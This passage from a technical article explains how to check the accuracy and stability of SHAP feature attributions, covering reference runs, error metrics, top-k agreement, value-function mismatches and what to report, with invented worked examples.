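The floor can also correct the measured error. If the two references have independent errors, their mean squared difference is twice the mean squared error of each. For example, if that difference is 0.00002, each reference has a mean squared error of 0.00001. If the mean squared difference between a lower-compute run and one reference is 0.0001, the run's own mean squared error is about 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.00009.

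Varying only the background can make an estimate look converged when it isn't. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026) explains a model of background noise in a Hubble Space Telescope camera and reports no improvement in reliability beyond 250 background rows. That may be enough for this model, but a plateau can also mean that another source of error dominates. In the example with A = 4 and B = 1, keeping 200 coalitions and going from 50 to 500 background rows takes ten times as many evaluations but lowers the variance only from 0.04 to 0.022, because sampling 200 coalitions contributes 0.02 regardless of the number of background rows.

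The sweep can use one set of evaluations for every setting. If the program saves the model's output for 2,048 coalitions on 400 background rows, smaller settings can use random subsets of those 819,200 outputs.

Averaging the attributions over many seeds helps to identify the kind of error. If the average approaches the reference, the error comes mostly from sampling. If a gap remains, as with a k-means background, the lower-compute setting is probably estimating a different quantity. The SHAP library's default limit of ten nonzero attributions can also leave a gap in models with more features, so the analyst should raise that limit before the sweep.

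### One good score can hide a bad explanation

Here are three invented runs for a model with four features.

| | a | b | c | d | Mean absolute error | Same top two? | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.045 | −0.005 | – | – | – |
| Run 1 | 0.300 | 0.045 | 0.050 | −0.005 | 0.0025 | No | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.095 | −0.005 | 0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes | 1 |

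Run 1 has the smallest error but swaps b and c, as in the first section's example. Run 2 ranks the features correctly but understates the effect of a by a third and doubles that of b. In run 3, d appears to raise the prediction when it lowers it.

The sign change in run 3 hardly matters if nobody reads attributions as small as 0.005. Features with almost no effect often change sign by chance, so it makes sense to count only changes above a stated size, such as 0.01.

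Top-k agreement also depends on the choice of k. For one neural network on the German Credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that the top two features differed between runs in 14% of comparisons and the top five in 46%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. An analyst should therefore set k to the number of features that users will see, before looking at the results.

Averages over explained rows can hide failures too. A mean absolute error of 0.005 could come from a small error everywhere, or from an error of 0.1 in 5% of explanations and none in the rest. Reporting the 95th or 99th percentile, or the share of rows above an acceptable limit, distinguishes these cases.

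**A correct total is not evidence that the attributions are accurate.** The attributions in all three runs add up to 0.39, the same total as the reference. KernelSHAP's constraint guarantees the total with any sample. Permutation sampling also gets it right, even with a single feature order, because the gains along the order add up to the difference between the first and last values. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that satisfy it by design. A wrong total is still a useful sign of a software fault or a mismatched model.

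### Matching the reference to the quantity

A reference is useful only if it estimates the same quantity as the method being tested. For f = abc with a and b grouped, the correct group value is 1/2, but the summed feature attributions are 2/3. Comparing the two would show an error of 0.167 that no larger budget could reduce. The right reference is a high-budget run with the same groups. A reference for Owen values also needs the same groups, and a reference for PartitionExplainer needs the same tree.

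Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs a reference that uses the same tree and training counts. In the earlier two-feature tree, the correct path-dependent attribution for x₁ is 0.208, but the marginal value is 0.1875. If an analyst used background TreeSHAP as the reference, this gap would appear as an error in a faster path-dependent algorithm, even if that algorithm were exact. For shallow trees, the analyst can compute a suitable reference by evaluating every coalition directly from the training counts.

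Comparing different quantities can still be useful, as long as the gap between them isn't reported as sampling error. A bank that wants to replace 30 feature attributions with five group values could first compare its fast grouped run with a grouped reference to measure the run's error. It could then compare that reference with the feature attributions summed within each group to see how much grouping changes the explanation.

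Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order for investigating disagreement between two methods. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same model output at the same level of detail, compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error against a higher-budget reference. The disagreement is substantive only if these checks find no cause.

### What to report

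Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The table applies it to SHAP.

| Checklist item | What to state for SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The exact model, its training data, and whether the output is a probability or log-odds |
| Features | Any groups or merged columns, and whether charts show signed or absolute values |
| Reference data | Which background rows, how many, and how the analyst chose them |
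| Value function | Marginal, conditional or path-dependent |
| Coalition strategy | The estimator and how it selects coalitions |
| Axioms | Which Shapley properties hold for the method used |
| Approximation | Coalition budget, random seeds, standard errors and any convergence test |
| Sanity checks | Whether attributions change after randomizing the model's weights or shuffling its training labels |
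| Evaluation | At least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability |
| Known failure modes | Correlated features, unrealistic hybrid rows and other risks in this setting |

The report should also state the library version and software settings. For KernelSHAP, the settings in the SHAP documentation include the coalition budget, an option that converts probabilities to log-odds, and the limit on nonzero attributions.

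Naming the exact model matters because retraining can change the explanations too. Hwang and colleagues retrained their models with different random seeds. Compared with drawing a new background, this generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets but less on the two larger ones. If a company retrains often, users may learn little about the next version of a model from very precise attributions for the current one.

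Here is an invented example of a report that gives enough detail about the calculation:

> We explained predicted probabilities with KernelSHAP (SHAP 0.52.0), using the marginal value function, all 1,024 coalitions of ten features and no limit on nonzero attributions. We drew 400 background rows at random from the 36,000 training rows. For 200 random test rows and five background seeds, the mean absolute error against the full training background was 0.003. The top three features matched in 88% of explanations, and no attribution above 0.01 changed sign.

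Someone repeating the work would also need the saved model, the seeds and the identifiers of the background and test rows.

For an individual decision, Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the results of several runs instead of one. They give each feature's median attribution, the range of its attributions and ranks, and how often it was in the top three. For the unstable German Credit applicant described earlier, savings status had a median attribution of 0.055 over five runs, with a range of 0.028 to 0.065. Its rank varied from first to fourth, and it was in the top three in three of the runs.

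They call the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs the "stable core". This applicant had no such features, while the median applicant in the dataset had three. The cutoff is only illustrative, but an empty core is good grounds for increasing the compute budget before giving anyone a list of reasons.
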